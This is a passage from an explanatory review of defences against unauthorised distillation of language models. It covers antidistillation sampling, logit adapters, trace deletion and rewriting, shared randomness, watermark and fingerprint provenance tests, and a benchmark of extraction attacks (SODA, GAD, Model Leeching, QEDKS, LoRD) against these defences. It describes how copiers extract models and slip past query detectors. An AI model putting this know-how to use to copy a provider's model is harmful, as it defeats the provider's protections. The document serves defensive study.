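Anti-distillation keeps the reasoning visible but alters it so that a student model trained on it learns less. Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known method, antidistillation sampling. Among the tokens the teacher is likely to produce, it favours those that would most harm the student's training. The owner does not know what student a copier will train, so the method uses a small proxy student to estimate the harm.

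1. Before deployment, the owner calculates the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a set of problems, and the gradient $g$ of that loss. Moving the proxy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of $g$ makes it worse at those problems.
2. The owner makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its parameters slightly in that direction.
3. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the proxy also calculate probabilities for the next token.
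4. Each candidate token $x$ gets a harm score from the difference between the two copies:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\ln q_{\theta+\epsilon g}(x) - \ln q_{\theta}(x)}{\epsilon} \;\approx\; g \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln q_\theta(x).$$

5. The teacher samples its next token from tilted probabilities:

$$\tilde p(x) \;\propto\; p(x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(x)}.$$

Here $q$ is the proxy's probability, $p$ is the teacher's, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The right-hand side of the harm score is proportional to how much one training step on $x$ would raise the proxy's loss. A token that is more probable under the worsened copy therefore pushes a student towards worse performance.

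Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "then" 30% and "but" 10%, with $\tau = 1$, and suppose $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.5, 1 and 0 for the three words. The probabilities become 28%, 64% and 8%. Any one of these words might read well, but thousands of such choices can damage the text. In Hartman and colleagues' tests, about 59% of an average protected trace had no meaningful content, and the trace contained around 600 repeated tokens. At the strongest setting, the teacher's own accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 54.7% to 40.2%.

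Running the proxy during every answer also takes more time and memory. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, measured 89.2 seconds for a batch of answers, compared with 25.8 seconds for the unprotected teacher, and nearly twice the peak memory.

### Other ways to alter the reasoning

Dao and colleagues move this work into training with a method called CALA. They leave the teacher unchanged and train a small adapter that corrects its logits. A proxy student takes a temporary step that makes it worse at imitating the teacher, and the adapter learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy. Other loss terms keep the text close to what the teacher would normally write. When the two goals conflict, training gives more weight to the protective one so that the other cannot cancel it. After training,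 a batch of answers takes 31.5 seconds.

The table compares the two methods on school mathematics problems at similar levels of teacher accuracy. The last two columns show results after the copier discarded the 20% of traces that the student's starting model scored as least natural.

| Teacher's accuracy, CALA / sampling | Student, CALA | Student, sampling | Student after filtering, CALA | Student after filtering, sampling |
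|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% / 89.7% | 55.5% | 61.0% | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 83.5% / 84.0% | 50.8% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 56.7% |
| 79.2% / 78.9% | 47.3% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| 65.1% / 64.8% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 44.6% | 41.3% |

CALA did better before filtering, but its stronger settings hurt customers more than the student. Between the top and bottom rows, customers lose about 25 points of accuracy and the student loses 21, of which it regains 10 after filtering. Correct final answers can also come with bad reasoning. In a blind check, only 36 of 50 CALA traces were strictly valid, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance.

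Hartman and colleagues' own method, TARS, deletes sentences from finished traces. It picks sentences that strongly influence the rest of the solution, as measured by the teacher's attention to them when it processes later sentences. It first deletes expressions of doubt such as "Wait, I made a mistake", then plans, then self-checks. The final answer stays the same, so the teacher's accuracy does not change. On the school problems, an automatic judge rated the original traces 4.89 out of 5 as examples of reasoning. The score fell to 4.68 after five deletions, 3.12 after ten and 1.06 after thirty. Students trained on the edited mathematics traces generally did worse, and deleting random sentences had much less effect. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, TARS did not hinder the students.

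*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. A second language model rewrites each of the teacher's traces, following instructions that the researchers improved by testing them on proxy students. This cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both mathematics tests, and neither of the two countermeasures they tried restored it. The teacher's answers became more accurate, but the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do this, and it would have to pay to rewrite every answer.

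### Making accounts share their randomness

Lossless anti-distillation sampling, from Diao and colleagues, controls the random numbers a language model uses to choose among likely tokens. The provider sorts queries into groups by meaning, counts how many queries each account has made in each group, and determines the random numbers from the group and the count. This does not make any single answer worse.

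Suppose 50 accounts each ask their first question about quadratic equations. They all get the same random numbers, so their answers will be much more alike than usual. Each account's second question uses new random numbers, so a customer with one account sees the normal variety. A distiller who owns all 50 accounts pays for 50 answers but gets much less information than 50 ordinary answers would provide. In the simplest case, where all queries are identical, the theoretical bound on the gap between the student's training and test error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven.

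| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

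With the defence, the students improved 56% to 81% as much as they did with ordinary sampling. The test favoured the defence because the distiller asked every question in ten different wordings. Diao and colleagues expect a weaker effect when a distiller's questions cover many subjects. The method also affects honest groups that ask similar questions from many accounts, such as academics evaluating the model, and Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access.

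### Signals that a surrogate inherits

A provenance signal in a model's answers works much like the false entries in the *Feist* telephone directory. Ma and colleagues have the rewriting model insert a secret pairing of a trigger and a target phrase into 10% of the traces. The owner later gives a suspect model the trigger and checks whether it produces the target phrase.

| Student | Copies detected, 5 / 20 test queries | False alarms, 5 / 20 test queries |
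|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 100% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so even a result of no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. An older method, which replaced words with synonyms, raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials because models that had never seen its answers also used those synonyms.

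Other signals are statistical. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) studies watermarks that slightly favour certain tokens. Typically, the provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a quarter of the vocabulary, then slightly raises the logits of those tokens. A surrogate trained on enough of this text may acquire the same preference.

To test a suspect, the owner collects text from it and counts the favoured tokens. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's choices have nothing to do with the key, so each token has a 25% chance of being a favoured one. In 1,000 tokens, the expected count is 250, with a standard deviation of

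$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 13.7.$$

Suppose the suspect model produces 290 favoured tokens. That is 2.9 standard deviations above the expected count. The probability of getting a count at least this high by chance alone, called the p-value, is about 0.2%.

An owner who accuses every model with a p-value below 1% will wrongly accuse about one independent model in a hundred, so checking 500 of them would produce about five false accusations. Requiring at least 315 favoured tokens would lower the rate of false accusations to roughly one in a million, but then the suspect with 290 would not be accused even if it were a copy.

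The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent. If a model keeps repeating a phrase that happens to contain favoured tokens, the repetition alone will make the count high. Tests can reduce this problem by counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Evidence without planted signals

A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that the owner did not plant. To compare fingerprints, the owner asks their own model and the suspected copy the same questions and measures how often the answers agree, assuming that a copy will agree with the original more often than an unrelated model would.

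Dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced in 2021, relies on the owner's private training data. Training examples usually lie further from a classifier's decision boundary than new examples, and a surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs retains some of this difference. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for the private examples and for similar examples the owner never trained on. The null hypothesis is that the distances do not differ between the two sets. On standard image datasets, owners could reject it with over 99% confidence while revealing only 50 of their training images.

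These methods can lead to false accusations when developers train on similar data. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller et al., 2022) showed that dataset inference can identify a model as stolen when its developer used separate data from the same source. If two companies train on photographs from the same kind of camera, both models may be confident about the same pictures. Language-model developers all use large parts of the public web, so their models may well behave in similar ways without any copying.

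If a developer's web crawler collects watermarked answers that customers of another service have posted online, the developer's new model may inherit the watermark. A test could correctly detect it, but as in the case of Kimi K3, this would not show that the developer had queried the service. To prove unauthorised extraction, the owner would also need evidence of how the text reached the developer, such as account records.

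### A comparison under matched conditions

Most of these results come from the people who designed the defence. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, the October 2026 benchmark, evaluates six attacks and ten defences using the same models, queries and tests. The standard budget is 1,000 queries, drawn from a pool of 80% real chatbot requests and 20% questions about mathematics, science, facts and common sense.

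To compare the attacks, the researchers used Llama-3.3-70B as the victim and Llama-3.1-8B as the starting point for every surrogate. SODA first applies sequence-level distillation, then trains the surrogate to favour the victim's answers over its own. GAD trains the surrogate against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the surrogate's answers from the victim's. Model Leeching uses prompt templates and keeps only the final answers. QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups. LoRD is Liang and colleagues' method.

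| Attack | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the victim's answers | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Sequence-level distillation | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The similarity score compares the meaning of whole answers, so it is a looser measure than fidelity. No attack was best at everything. Model Leeching was nearly as accurate as the leading attacks, although its answers bore little resemblance to the victim's. GAD came last on average but first on school mathematics. The more elaborate training methods did not reliably beat simple imitation.

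More queries did not reliably help either. Sequence-level distillation scored 60.7% with 100 queries, 61.1% with 1,000 and 60.5% with 10,000, while the similarity of its answers fell from 0.343 with 100 queries to 0.139 with 10,000. Model Leeching's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.3%. The researchers did not adjust the surrogate's adapter settings for each query budget, which may explain part of the decline.

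If a hundred times as many answers hardly changed the surrogate's accuracy, most of that accuracy probably came from its starting model, leaving little for a defence to remove.

To test the defences, the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B as the victim, Qwen2.5-7B as the starting surrogate and at most three of the attacks. The table shows the percentage-point change in the surrogate's accuracy under anti-distillation. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's text is poor training data.

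| Defence | Sequence-level distillation | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Trace rewriting lowered accuracy in all three cases, but by less than one point. The drop was 61.3% in Ma and colleagues' tests, where the students trained on mathematics traces and took mathematics tests. The benchmark used mostly ordinary requests and broad tests, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that a large effect on mathematics is weak evidence of a large effect on general copying.

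The query detectors examined batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, whose generated questions resemble one another. MMD flagged none of the 20 batches from sequence-level distillation, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. Those queries were mostly real chatbot requests, and the batches were much smaller than the 1,500 queries Liu and colleagues used. PRADA also flagged one of the four honest batches, but four batches are too few to measure any detector's false-alarm rate.

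Three provenance methods planted signals in the victim's answers. GINSEW hides a wave-like pattern in the token probabilities, and its score stayed practically at zero. Antidistillation fingerprinting chooses tokens that a student should readily pick up, but it gave no signal for two attacks and almost none for the other. The p-values for Sander and colleagues' test are the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such evidence:

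| Attack | Surrogate trained on ordinary answers | Surrogate trained on watermarked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level distillation | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |

The QEDKS surrogate trained on ordinary answers had no exposure to the watermark. If the test's assumptions held, a model with no such exposure would get a p-value this low about once in 38 million tests. The assumptions must have failed for this model's text, and an owner relying on the p-value alone would have confidently made a false accusation.

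DuFFin, the fingerprinting method in the benchmark, compared answers to 508 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Copied from the victim? | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | no | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | no | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | yes | 25.4% |
| Sequence-level surrogate | yes | 25.2% |

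A randomly chosen surrogate has higher agreement than a randomly chosen unrelated model only 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two highest scores belong to models from the victim's developer, which probably share much of the victim's training data. Mistral, from a different company, also scored above two of the three surrogates.

The researchers also tested whether signals survive when a copier rewrites the answers before training, by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. Rewriting weakened Sander and colleagues' signal but had no consistent effect on GINSEW's. All the signals were too weak before rewriting for this to be a good test. Rewriting also made the surrogates' answers much less like the victim's, and translation lowered their accuracy by 5 to 11 points. Ma and colleagues found that their trigger phrases remained detectable after the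 rewriting they tried, but they tested this only on mathematics traces.

### Whether useful answers always teach

Reasoning traces help users by setting out the intermediate steps, and, as Dao and colleagues note, the same steps make the traces good training data. This suggests a general argument against anti-distillation. If customers value correct, clear and complete answers, and student models learn best from such answers, an owner can protect a model from distillation only by making its answers worse.

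No defence can reduce the training value of a useful service to zero, because a correct final answer is itself a training label. Even if a developer hides or scrambles all the reasoning, a copier can still train a model by rewarding it when its own reasoning reaches the same answer.

A customer usually needs one good answer, while a distiller needs thousands of different ones. Shared randomness reduces that variety without making any single answer worse. Many customers also don't need probabilities or raw reasoning, so withholding these can have little effect on them.

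The argument also does not address how much harder a defence can make copying. An attacker who avoids detection or rewrites answers often gets a worse surrogate, and one who faces shared randomness has to ask more varied questions. These obstacles might stop a small company that pays the official price, but are less likely to stop a large laboratory that buys access at a 70% discount and can get three times as many answers for the same money.

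If the provider alters every answer, honest customers also get worse reasoning because a few accounts are copying. If it alters answers only for suspected accounts, the defence depends on detectors that are still unreliable when a copier's queries look like ordinary ones. Defences that leave individual answers intact are therefore easier to justify for general use than those that damage the text, even if they hinder the student model less.
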